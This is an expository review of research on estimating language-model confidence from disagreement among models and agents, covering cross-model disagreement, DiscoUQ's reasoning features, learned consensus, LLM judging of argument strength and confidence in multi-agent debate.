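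Errors are still less correlated between different models than between samples of one model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared repeated samples from the best single model with a group of six models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 among the samples and 0.42 among the models. With three votes on each side, the mixed group was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate. When Chen combined models of unequal accuracy, the majority vote was usually worse than the best member, because weaker models outvoted it.

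### Adding disagreement between models to self-consistency

A model that repeats the same wrong answer shows no spread in its samples, but other models may give different answers. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use this to detect confident errors. They sample responses from the model in question and from a few others of similar size, and score how similar each pair of responses is in meaning, with 1 for identical meanings. They then compute two quantities:

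- The model's inconsistency with itself is 1 minus the average similarity among its own responses.
- The extra disagreement with other models is the average similarity among its own responses minus the average similarity between its responses and theirs.

Suppose a model always gives the same answer and its responses have an average similarity of 0.2 to those of the other models. Its inconsistency is 0 and its extra disagreement is 0.8, for a total of 0.8. Adding the two quantities cancels the self-similarity, so the total is the average dissimilarity between this model's responses and those of the other models.

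Hamidieh and colleagues tested five instruct models with seven to nine billion parameters on ten tasks, including factual questions, maths, translation and summarization. Each score used ten samples per question, either all from one model or two from each of five models. Averaged over the five models, the total score had a higher AUROC than self-consistency on every task. The gains included 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on a set of conversational questions and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. On SimpleQA, the total score raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

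Disagreement with other models was most informative when a model's own answers were so consistent that self-consistency could no longer help separate right from wrong. Among the most self-consistent 5% of responses, wrong responses showed clearly more disagreement with other models than right ones did. The difference shrank as the model became less consistent. An earlier method by Xue and colleagues consulted a second model only when self-consistency was middling, so it would not have checked these confident errors. Measuring disagreement between models works less well when a question has many good answers, because two sound summaries of an article can differ in meaning and the score counts the difference as uncertainty.

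Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a cheaper method in which the second model, the verifier, only reads the first model's answer. Cross-model perplexity measures how improbable the verifier finds the answer's tokens:

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t)\right),$$

where $p_v(y_t)$ is the probability the verifier gives to token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens, given the question and the earlier tokens. A value of 1 means the verifier fully expected the answer. Across 15 pairs of models on MMLU, CMP had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the entropy of the first model's own tokens.

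In one pair of models, the average CMP was 154 times as high when only the first model was wrong as when both were right, while the first model's own entropy barely changed. There was no such jump in CMP when the second model, the verifier, was wrong too.

Gorbett and Jana also compared CMP with semantic entropy and with a simple check of whether the verifier gives the same answer as the first model when it answers the question itself. The table shows the average AUROC over pairs in which the verifier's accuracy exceeded the first model's by more than five percentage points.

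| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with source text | TriviaQA without | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Same answer from the verifier | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

On three of the four benchmarks, one answer from a second model, the verifier, was more informative than ten samples from the first. The verifiers' higher accuracy explains some of this, especially on GSM8K, where one verifier was right 90% of the time and the models it checked were right as little as 24% of the time. In such a case, using the verifier's answer would be simpler.

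Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, combine the two kinds of disagreement within semantic entropy. If $p_i$ is model $i$'s distribution over groups of answers and $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions, their collaborative entropy with equal weights for $K$ models is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i H(p_i) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p).$$

The first term is high when individual models are unsure, and the second is high when they disagree. If two models are each certain of a different answer, the terms are 0 and 0.69, whereas if each is split evenly between those two answers, the terms are 0.69 and 0. Both sums are 0.69 because the total always equals $H(\bar p)$, the entropy of the pooled answers. Separating the terms is useful because more samples or a better prompt may help an unsure model but won't resolve a conflict between two confident ones.

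On 200 TriviaQA questions, collaborative entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 with three models, compared with 0.69 for the models' average semantic entropy. With two models, the values were 0.68 and 0.67. However, when the system used these scores to decide which questions to answer, collaborative entropy gave no higher accuracy than semantic entropy at any cutoff. The gain in AUROC therefore needs confirmation on a larger sample.

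### Varying the question instead of the model

Copies of one model can also disagree usefully if each starts from a different question. Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, observed that a model may give a wrong answer to a question consistently and still answer correctly when a related question calls for the same fact. Their method, DiverseAgentEntropy, works in four steps:

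1. The model writes several questions that all require the fact in the original question, some as paraphrases and some from other angles.
2. Five agents, all copies of the model, each answer one of these questions.
3. The agents exchange answers in pairs and may revise their answer to the original question.
4. The system computes the entropy of the final answers, giving less weight to agents that changed their minds often.

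If there were $R$ rounds and agent $j$ changed its answer in $r_j$ of them, its weight is proportional to $R - r_j + 1$. Suppose that after four rounds three agents agree and have never changed their answer, while one of the two that disagree has changed once and the other three times. The weights are 5, 5, 5, 4 and 2, so the majority has 15/21 of the total, or 71%, instead of the 60% it would have with equal weights.

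Feng and colleagues tested the method on five sets of factual questions, including some about obscure subjects and some with false premises. Across all questions, its AUROC was 0.83 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.71 for Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.79 and 0.69 for semantic entropy over five sampled answers to the original question. The baseline used fewer model calls, so some of the gain may come from the additional computation.

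Even on questions where all five agents eventually agreed on the right answer, 19% of their first answers were wrong on average. This suggests that a single wording often fails to bring out what a model knows. But varying the questions was not enough without the exchange between agents. Claude had to decline 34% of the questions to reach 86% accuracy on the rest without the exchange, compared with only 14% to reach 85% with it.

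The system declines to answer when the entropy is above a threshold. The lenient threshold is the entropy of a 3–1–1 split, and the strict one is the entropy of a 3–2 split. With equal weights, the strict version answers after a 3–2 vote but declines after a 3–1–1 vote, even though the 3–1–1 vote would deserve more confidence if errors were independent and evenly spread.

AUROC measures only discrimination, although Feng and colleagues describe their higher AUROC as better calibration, and Hamidieh and colleagues use "calibration" similarly. Turning an entropy into a probability still requires post-hoc calibration.

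### Errors that every agent shares

Chen proves that, for three or more models, the error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them are wrong, so these measurements are not enough to show how reliable a unanimous vote is. For example, two panels of three agents might each face four equally common kinds of yes-or-no question.

| Kind of question | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
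| 1 | All three wrong | All three right |
| 2 | Only the first agent wrong | Only the first agent right |
| 3 | Only the second agent wrong | Only the second agent right |
| 4 | Only the third agent wrong | Only the third agent right |

In both panels, each agent is wrong half the time and any two agents are both wrong a quarter of the time, so the pairwise correlations between their errors are zero. But a unanimous vote is always wrong in panel A and always right in panel B.

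Real models fall between these extremes. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 competition maths problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Multiple-choice tests can hide such failures, because with enough models one is likely to pick the right option by luck. When Chen removed the options from 79 GPQA questions, all the models got the same ten wrong, compared with none in the multiple-choice version.

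When all the agents are wrong, they may still give different answers, and that spread serves as a warning. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed on 160 of more than 12,000 questions, but at least 36 of them chose the same wrong option on only seven. Some of that agreement was due to flawed questions. A small panel with few options is more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 sentence pairs, of which they got 290 right and 29 wrong. There were 51 pairs that all nine got wrong, so they gave the same wrong label on more than half of those.

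On those 29, disagreement is zero by any measure. A different check can find some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. If both accept only the false one, their answers are consistent, so the check can't distinguish them from correct answers.

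Gorbett and colleagues proved that two models' answers alone give only a range for how often both accept the false claim in a pair. The lower limit is the share of pairs on which both models accept both claims, and the upper limit is the share on which they accept at least one claim in common. The true value could be at either limit. If the models never contradict themselves and agree on every pair, the range is 0% to 100%.

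## Evidence overlap, argument strength and other features of disagreement

A vote count treats all 3–2 splits alike, whether the two dissenters misread the question or noticed a fact that the majority overlooked. Jiang designed DiscoUQ to tell such cases apart. It turns the agents' reasoning into numbers and fits a function that uses them to estimate the probability that the majority is right.

The panel consists of five copies of Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model, each with a different role: analytical reasoner, devil's advocate, knowledge-focused agent, intuitive responder and systematic verifier. Each agent writes up to 800 tokens. Jiang gave the panel 2,750 questions from four benchmarks: 687 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require several unstated steps of reasoning, 746 from three MMLU subjects (logical fallacies, philosophy and professional medicine), 817 from TruthfulQA,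 and 500 school science questions from ARC-Challenge. The agents disagreed on 1,624 of the 2,750 questions, or 59%.

### Features read from the reasoning

After a divided vote, the same language model reads all five responses and makes six judgments about them. Suppose the question is whether Julius Caesar could have eaten a tomato. Three agents say yes, because tomatoes are central to Italian cooking and Caesar lived in Rome. Two say no, because tomatoes reached Europe from the Americas about 1,500 years after his death.

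| Feature | Definition | In the tomato example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence overlap | How far the two sides cite the same facts | Low |
| New information from the minority | How far the minority raises points that the majority did not | High |
| Minority argument strength | How sound the minority's logic is, whether or not its answer is correct | High |
| Assurance of the majority's language | How certain the majority sounds | High if it says "certainly", low if it says "probably" |
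| Complexity | How complex the reasoning is across all agents | Low |
| Point of divergence | Whether the two sides part at the initial framing (early), at an intermediate step (middle) or only at the conclusion (late) | Early |

The first five are scores between 0 and 1. The point of divergence is encoded as three indicators (early, middle and late), one of which is 1 and the others 0. With the vote share, this makes nine numbers per question.

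### Distances between the agents' texts

A second set of features requires no further calls to the language model. A smaller model, BGE-large, turns each agent's reasoning into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that can be treated as an arrow in space. Texts with similar content get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two arrows is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

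The table shows the seven measures for an invented two-dimensional example. The majority's three arrows point at 0°, 10° and 20°, and the minority's two point at 60° and 70°. A centroid is the average of a group's arrows.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall dispersion | Mean distance between all pairs of agents | 0.27 |
| Majority cohesion | Mean distance between pairs within the majority | 0.03 |
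| Minority cohesion | Mean distance between pairs within the minority | 0.02 |
| Cluster distance | Distance between the two groups' centroids | 0.43 |
| Minority outlier degree | Mean distance from minority agents to the majority's centroid | 0.43 |
| Majority centrality | Distance from the majority's centroid to the centroid of all agents | 0.07 |
| Principal-component ratio | Share of the variation that lies along a single line | 0.99 |

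Here the two groups are compact and far apart, which could happen if each side had its own line of argument. If the five arrows were mixed together, the agents would have written similar texts but reached different answers.

Text similarity can miss differences in correctness. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, describes a maths problem on which two models wrote nearly identical solutions, but one made a small arithmetic slip and got the wrong answer. The solutions' embeddings were still close together. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses the same kind of similarity to decide which content-moderation cases to pass to a person, but does not claim to identify why agents disagree. They may disagree because of conflicting values, missing context, the wording of their prompts or chance.

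### From features to a probability

DiscoUQ's main version uses logistic regression, which adds up the features $x_j$, each multiplied by a coefficient $b_j$, to get the log-odds that the majority is right:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_j.$$

Jiang does not report the fitted coefficients, so those in the table are invented. Their signs mostly follow the paper's account of which patterns favour the majority. Both votes are 3–2.

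| Feature | Invented coefficient | Vote A: value | Vote A: contribution | Vote B: value | Vote B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.8 | | −0.80 | | −0.80 |
| Vote share | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| Evidence overlap | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| New information from the minority | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.06 | 0.8 | −0.48 |
| Minority argument strength | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.30 | 0.8 | −0.80 |
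| Assurance of the majority's language | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Complexity | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.16 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| Point of divergence | +0.2 late, −0.2 early | late | 0.20 | early | −0.20 |
| Total log-odds | | | 1.76 | | −0.60 |
| Probability that the majority is right | | | 85% | | 35% |

Vote share alone would give both majorities 60% confidence. On a yes-or-no question, 35% confidence in the majority's answer means 65% in the minority's, so a system could switch to the minority's answer. DiscoUQ keeps the majority's answer and only lowers the confidence assigned to it.

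Jiang also tested a version that uses logistic regression on vote share and the seven embedding measures, and another that uses a small neural network on all the features plus the agents' average stated confidence. He tested each version by dividing a benchmark's questions into five parts and predicting each part with a function fitted on the other four.

### Results on four benchmarks

The table gives averages over the four benchmarks. The aggregator is a single call to the same language model, which reads the five responses and gives its own answer and confidence.

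| Method | Fitted on labelled questions | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | No | 0.770 | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Stated confidence of the majority's agents | No | 0.724 | 0.128 | 0.144 |
| Aggregator | No | 0.791 | 0.098 | 0.105 |
| DiscoUQ, features read from the reasoning | Yes | 0.802 | 0.036 | 0.101 |
| DiscoUQ, embedding measures | Yes | 0.773 | 0.040 | 0.110 |
| DiscoUQ, neural network | Yes | 0.790 | 0.042 | 0.106 |

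The version that reads the reasoning had the best average on all three measures, although its lead over the aggregator in AUROC and Brier score is small. Its AUROC was higher than the aggregator's on StrategyQA (0.706 against 0.670), MMLU (0.870 against 0.822) and TruthfulQA (0.867 against 0.805). On ARC-Challenge its AUROC was 0.766, below both the aggregator (0.868) and vote share (0.796). The majority was right on 96% of the ARC-Challenge questions, which leaves only about 20 errors to detect. The 95% confidence interval for DiscoUQ's AUROC there runs from 0.64 to 0.88.

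The embedding measures added almost nothing to vote share's AUROC. The neural network using every feature did worse than the regression using only nine of them.

The benefit also depended on how divided the agents were. After 4–1 votes on TruthfulQA (243 questions), DiscoUQ had an AUROC of 0.902. Vote share cannot rank these questions because it is 80% for all of them, so the reasoning contained information that the vote did not. After closer votes on MMLU (252 questions), DiscoUQ raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.814. Averaged over the benchmarks, however, the aggregator did better than DiscoUQ after close votes, with an AUROC of 0.736 against 0.711.

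On MMLU questions where the vote was close, accuracy was 17.9% where DiscoUQ's confidence was lowest and 84.6% where it was highest. Random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so question difficulty alone may not explain the 17.9%. Some agents could have reached the 800-token limit before giving an answer, in which case DiscoUQ would partly be detecting incomplete responses.

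DiscoUQ also let the panel answer more questions at a fixed accuracy. At 95% accuracy, the panel could answer 65.6% of the MMLU questions with DiscoUQ, compared with 40.4% using vote share. On TruthfulQA, it could answer 77.5% with DiscoUQ, compared with 57.2% using vote share. The aggregator could answer 91.2% of the MMLU questions and 70.5% of the TruthfulQA questions.

### The comparison with the aggregator

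The aggregator's answer can differ from the majority's, and Jiang scores the aggregator's confidence against its own answer. The two AUROCs are therefore computed on different sets of right and wrong answers. On MMLU, the aggregator was right on at least 90% of the questions, while the majority was right on fewer. The aggregator also had a better Brier score on MMLU (0.071 against 0.096) and a slightly better one on ARC-Challenge (0.046 against 0.048). For getting correct answers to MMLU questions, the aggregator is the better choice despite its lower AUROC.

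The aggregator also saw at most 1,200 characters of each response, so it could miss the end of a long argument. Its output was limited to 100 tokens, too few to reason at length. It had no labelled questions for correcting its confidence with a method such as Platt scaling, which could have lowered its ECE.

DiscoUQ needs fewer extra calls than the aggregator (1,624 instead of 2,750) because it analyses only divided votes. But its calls are longer, and Jiang reports 2,799 extra tokens per question for DiscoUQ and 1,387 for the aggregator. The embedding version needs no extra calls to the language model.

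### How much the labelled questions contribute

Most of DiscoUQ's improvement in calibration probably comes from fitting on labelled questions. Logistic regression minimises the cross-entropy loss, and at the minimum the derivative with respect to the constant $b_0$ is zero:

$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i) = 0,$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence and $y_i$ the outcome, as in the Brier score. On the questions used for fitting, average confidence therefore equals accuracy, whatever the features are. Even with useless features, the regression would have a low ECE on similar questions, because it would give every answer the panel's overall accuracy.

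Jiang instead attributes the low ECE to informative features and argues that vote share is coarse because it takes only a few values. But a score with few values can be perfectly calibrated if each value equals the accuracy of the answers that receive it. On TruthfulQA, unfitted vote share had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.062 for DiscoUQ's main version.

On ARC-Challenge, vote share had an ECE of 0.089 with an accuracy of 96%, which suggests an average vote share of about 87%. This underconfidence is likely due partly to the devil's advocate, which is prompted to consider why the obvious answer might be wrong and so may dissent even on easy questions. A function of vote share alone, fitted to labelled questions, could correct it by giving a 4–1 vote on such questions a probability of being right close to 1.

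The fairest baseline is therefore vote share fitted on the same labels, but Jiang reports no ECE for it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) later made that comparison on other panels in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*. DiscoUQ and vote share had almost the same ECE (0.071 and 0.070) and differed slightly in AUROC (0.735 and 0.726).

AUROC better measures what the features add, because a monotone correction of vote share cannot raise it. In Jiang's experiments, the average AUROC gain over vote share was 0.032.

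### Which features carry the information

To find out which features matter, Jiang removed them one at a time and repeated the test on StrategyQA.

| Features used | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.706 | |
| Without the assurance of the majority's language | 0.683 | −0.023 |
| Without complexity | 0.699 | −0.007 |
| Without vote share | 0.699 | −0.007 |
| Without the indicator for late divergence | 0.702 | −0.004 |
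| Vote share only | 0.637 | −0.069 |

The features read from the reasoning clearly help as a group, but the table has no rows for evidence overlap, new information or minority argument strength, the features that motivate the method. The feature that mattered most was how assured the majority's language was, which is a matter of tone. This is somewhat surprising, since hedging was only a weak sign of error in *Wrong with Confidence*. Perhaps hedging is more informative once the agents have disagreed.

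Removing one feature at a time can also understate its importance. If evidence overlap and the point of divergence carry much the same information, the regression can still use one when the other is removed. The differences of 0.004 and 0.007 are small compared with the 95% interval for the full model's AUROC, which runs from 0.661 to 0.751.

A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.730 on the same nine features. It can learn combinations of features that a weighted sum cannot express. For example, new information may matter only when the argument containing it is strong. Jiang kept the logistic regression because it is easier to interpret and calibrate.

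Jiang argues that the majority is typically right when both sides use the same evidence and diverge only at the conclusion, but the paper's direct evidence for this is thin. Among StrategyQA's close votes, the majority was right on 60.3% of the 116 questions with high overlap and late divergence, which is almost exactly what the 60% vote share already implied. It was right on only two of the eight questions with low overlap. If the true accuracy were 60%, two or fewer right answers out of eight would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

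Similar reasoning with different conclusions may even be a bad sign. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) grouped cases by whether agents reasoned alike and whether they reached the same conclusion, then compared how much human annotators disagreed in each group. Human disagreement was highest where the agents reasoned alike but concluded differently (0.782 on a 0-to-1 scale, 76 cases), followed by 0.751 where both reasoning and conclusions differed (382 cases). The gap is small, and disagreement among people is not the same as error. When agents reason alike but conclude differently, a dissenter may have made a mistake at the last step if the question is factual, or the evidence may support both answers if it is a question of judgment.

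### Unanimous votes

The agents all agreed on 1,126 questions (41% of the total). DiscoUQ does not analyse the reasoning in these cases and instead assigns default values of full evidence overlap, zero minority strength and no point of divergence. Because these values are the same for every unanimous vote, the regression gives every unanimous answer the same confidence. If unanimous panels are right on 90% of the labelled questions, for example, the regression can learn to assign 90% confidence instead of 100%. But it cannot identify which unanimous answers are wrong, so it does little about the errors that all copies of a model share.

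The method as described would give an AUROC of about 0.5 for unanimous votes, but Jiang reports 0.59 on StrategyQA and attributes the difference to the agents' stated confidence and an earlier analysis of their reasoning. However, stated confidence is not among the nine features of this version, and Jiang writes elsewhere in the paper that the analysis covers only divided votes. The gain must therefore depend on an input that the description leaves out.

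### New benchmarks and mixed panels

A deployed system would face questions unlike those used for fitting. Jiang simulated this by fitting on three benchmarks and testing on the fourth. The main version's average AUROC stayed at 0.802. It fell on StrategyQA (from 0.706 to 0.679) and rose on ARC-Challenge (from 0.766 to 0.801), where the other benchmarks supplied many more examples of errors. The neural network gained more from the larger training set. Its average rose from 0.781 to 0.824, the best in the paper.

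The ranking of answers thus transferred well, at least between benchmarks that the same panel answered. Jiang gives no ECE for this test, so it is unclear whether the probabilities also transferred. A constant fitted on harder benchmarks would tend to understate confidence on ARC-Challenge, where the panel was right 96% of the time.

In another test, Llama 3.1 8B replaced Qwen in two of the five roles.

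| Benchmark and panel | Divided votes | AUROC, vote share | AUROC, DiscoUQ | DiscoUQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, Qwen only | 53.0% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.059 |
| StrategyQA, mixed | 45.6% | 0.675 | 0.687 | 0.012 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen only | 54.3% | 0.798 | 0.867 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA, mixed | 49.2% | 0.881 | 0.904 | 0.023 |

The mixed panel made vote share more informative, and most of DiscoUQ's advantage disappeared. On StrategyQA, DiscoUQ did worse with the mixed panel than with Qwen alone. Analysing the reasoning may therefore be most useful when the agents are copies of one model, because their votes are less informative.

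Oddly, mixing two models reduced disagreement. Jiang suggests that the weaker Llama tends to side with the majority, but the agents answer independently and cannot see which side that is. If the agents are numbered in the order the paper lists them, Llama took over the roles of devil's advocate and intuitive responder. A smaller model may follow the devil's advocate role less consistently, which would change the number of divided votes and what a dissenting vote means.

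### A learned consensus engine

DiscoUQ rates the majority's answer, but a system can also learn which agent's answer to choose. Kallem trained such a system on answers from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B to questions from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short story. It computes several groups of features for each answer:

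- the embedding similarity between this response and the others, and the size of the cluster it belongs to
- overlap in wording, length and phrases such as "therefore"
- scores from Mistral 7B, prompted as a "strict but fair logic teacher", for coherence, consistency and completeness
- the model's stated confidence, its token probabilities and its past accuracy on the benchmark

The best version was a graph attention network, which treats each answer as a point and links answers whose similarity is at least 0.7. It then updates each answer's features with a weighted average of its neighbours' features, using weights learned from labelled questions, and outputs a probability that each answer is correct.

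| Method | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.8% | 38.7% | 70.1% | 42.3% | 52.2% |
| Best single model | 62.5% | 41.8% | 73.2% | 45.1% | 55.6% |
| Learned consensus | 68.2% | 46.7% | 76.0% | 50.1% | 60.3% |

The panel was less accurate than the best single model when it took a majority vote, but more accurate when it learned which members to trust. The learned system was also better calibrated. When it gave a confidence between 80% and 90%, it was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 65% for the best single model. Its Brier score was roughly 10% lower.

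Kallem measured the value of each group of features by removing it from a version based on decision trees, which had an average accuracy of 59.1%. Accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points without similarity and clusters, 3.8 without stated confidence and past accuracy, 2.1 without the judged quality of the reasoning, and 1.4 without wording. Embeddings look far more useful here than in DiscoUQ because this system has no feature that counts matching answers, so similarity has to stand in for the vote. DiscoUQ already includes vote share, so its embedding measures can only add what the vote misses.

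The loss of 2.1 points is more direct evidence for judged reasoning than DiscoUQ's ablation. But several details make Kallem's results hard to rely on. Kallem reports using 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817. Any repeated questions could have appeared in both the training and test sets. Two of the three case studies describe a correct minority of two models outweighing a larger group, which is impossible with three models. Each test set has only 200 questions, so the gain on HellaSwag amounts to about six questions.

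### Can a model judge argument strength?

Minority argument strength is supposed to measure how sound the minority's logic is, whether or not its answer is correct. If the model instead gives higher scores to fluent or assured writing, the score measures persuasiveness. Jiang does not compare the scores with human judgments, and the same model wrote the arguments and scored them.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews experiments in which models tended to call a syllogism valid when its conclusion was plausible, even if it didn't follow from the premises. A model scoring the arguments of a five-member panel could likewise rate the minority's logic highly because it agrees with the minority's answer. The score might then predict correctness well, but it would amount to a sixth vote from the same model, prone to the same errors.

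Comparisons with people give mixed results. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, asked 12 open-weight models which of two arguments was better in each of three respects: logical quality (whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion), rhetorical quality (whether the argument would persuade its audience) and dialectical quality (whether it helps to resolve the disagreement). The models made 13,952 comparisons that people had already made.

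The best model, Llama 70B, agreed with people in 53.0% of comparisons of logical quality, where the choices were A, B or a tie. Always answering A would have matched people in 48.3%. Ocampo and colleagues call the model's agreement moderate because its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.493. But their random baseline has a kappa of 0.29 when it should be about zero, so their kappas seem inflated. An ordinary kappa calculated from the reported percentages would be closer to 0.2. Rankings built from many comparisons matched better, with a correlation of 0.47 between the model's and people's.

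Agreement was almost identical for the three kinds of quality, at 53.0%, 52.8% and 53.0%. This could mean they are equally hard to judge, as Ocampo and colleagues conclude, but the same result would appear if the model's three answers all reflected a single overall assessment.

Human ratings are also an uncertain standard for argument strength, because raters often disagree. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had four models argue 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had split. Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs (kappa = 0.116). *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) also found low agreement between human raters about persuasiveness (0.188 on a similar scale), although the overall ranking of the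 debaters was stable. Averages over many arguments may therefore be meaningful even when a single score is not, but DiscoUQ needs a score for each question.

Experiments by Suttle and Lillis suggest that models respond to both substance and style. In all eight tests, a model given a summary of the real arguments in a case beat a copy of itself without the summary, winning 51% to 68% of trials. Only one of these results was statistically significant on its own, but eight wins out of eight are unlikely to be chance. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither law graduate ranked it last. All four Qwen3 judges also tended to side with the advocate who made more arguments, whereas Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer.

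The number of arguments is hard to establish. Two research assistants counted the separate points in 50 of these submissions and reached the same count for only one submission. DiscoUQ's scores for evidence overlap and new information require similar decisions about what counts as the same point.

Other experiments found that polished reasoning can make wrong answers more convincing. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges made some use of the reasoning as evidence, but reasoning that looked high-quality misled them too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion. An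 agent that sincerely argues for a wrong answer could therefore mislead the scoring model.

Confident wording has a less predictable effect. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that phrases expressing certainty or doubt influenced all five judges tested, though more capable judges were less affected. In one test, the judges preferred neutral to emphatic wording.

An argument-strength score can be useful for calibration even if it measures fluency rather than sound logic. If fluent minority arguments tend to be right on the labelled questions, the regression will give them the appropriate weight. But if newer agents write equally fluent arguments for right and wrong answers, the old coefficient would lower confidence in the majority for no good reason. Rewriting the same minority arguments in plainer or more polished prose, without changing any of their steps,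 would show how much the score depends on style.

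## What discussion between agents does to their confidence

Except for DiverseAgentEntropy, the methods described so far use answers that agents gave independently. Unlike a vote, discussion could let agents revise their answers. An agent that misread the question might notice its mistake when it reads a peer's argument, and an agent that guessed might find that another has a good reason for a different answer.

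### Collaborative Calibration

Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation*, proposed an early procedure for improving confidence through discussion. Collaborative Calibration requires no training and works as follows:

1. Specialist agents answer the question. Some write out their reasoning, some write a program, some split the question into parts and search for the answers, and some first write down relevant background knowledge. The system gives more places to the kinds of specialist that were better calibrated on labelled questions from the same task.
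2. Each specialist gives a confidence, taken from its token probabilities where these are available and stated in words or numbers otherwise.
3. GPT-3.5 groups answers with the same meaning into stances and records how many agents hold each stance and their average confidence.
4. A second set of agents, all copies of GPT-3.5, each receive a stance to defend. Stances with more votes get more defenders.
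5. These agents write arguments and rate one another's for logical consistency, factuality, clarity and conciseness. They also list each argument's premises, and a search agent checks them where necessary.
6. Each agent reads one argument for its stance and one against, along with the ratings. It then votes again and explains whether its confidence should change.
7. In a separate call, each agent states a new confidence. The system takes the majority's answer and averages the new confidences.

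With groups of six agents, this method gave a lower ECE than other training-free methods on four of six tasks. The search step matters because it can bring in facts that none of the agents had.

### Why an opposing argument should lower confidence

Suppose an agent is 80% confident in its answer to a yes-or-no question. It then learns that a second agent, which is right 70% of the time and errs independently, gave the opposite answer. The odds fall from 4 to 1 to 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1, so the first agent's confidence should drop to 63%. If the second agent had agreed, it should have risen to 90%. The first agent should expect agreement 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), and

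$$0.62 \times 90.3\% + 0.38 \times 63.2\% = 80\%.$$

If agents are well calibrated before and after discussion, the rises and falls in their confidence in a fixed claim cancel out on average. If that confidence rises on average over many discussions, it was either too low at the start or too high at the end. But average confidence in whichever answer an agent currently prefers can legitimately rise, because the agent may switch to a better answer.

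An argument for an assigned stance is weaker evidence than a freely chosen answer, because a language model can write a case for almost anything. Only the argument's quality is informative, so Collaborative Calibration includes ratings and premise checks. An agent may also overrate a stance it has just defended because it treats the stance as its own, and this ownership bias could work against the procedure.

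### Debates in which both sides expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round debates on six policy motions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After every speech, each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two sides' ratings should average 50. Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves in three further settings.

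| Setting | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies, numbers visible to both sides | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
| Copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

Average confidence started too high in three of the four settings and rose in all four. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with a confidence of at least 75. This result doesn't depend on who won, so it holds even though the AI judges often disagreed.

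Average confidence rose less, from 67.0 to 70.1, when Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider why the opponent could win. They suggest several causes of the rise, including preference training and a tendency to discount contrary evidence, but their experiments do not separate these.

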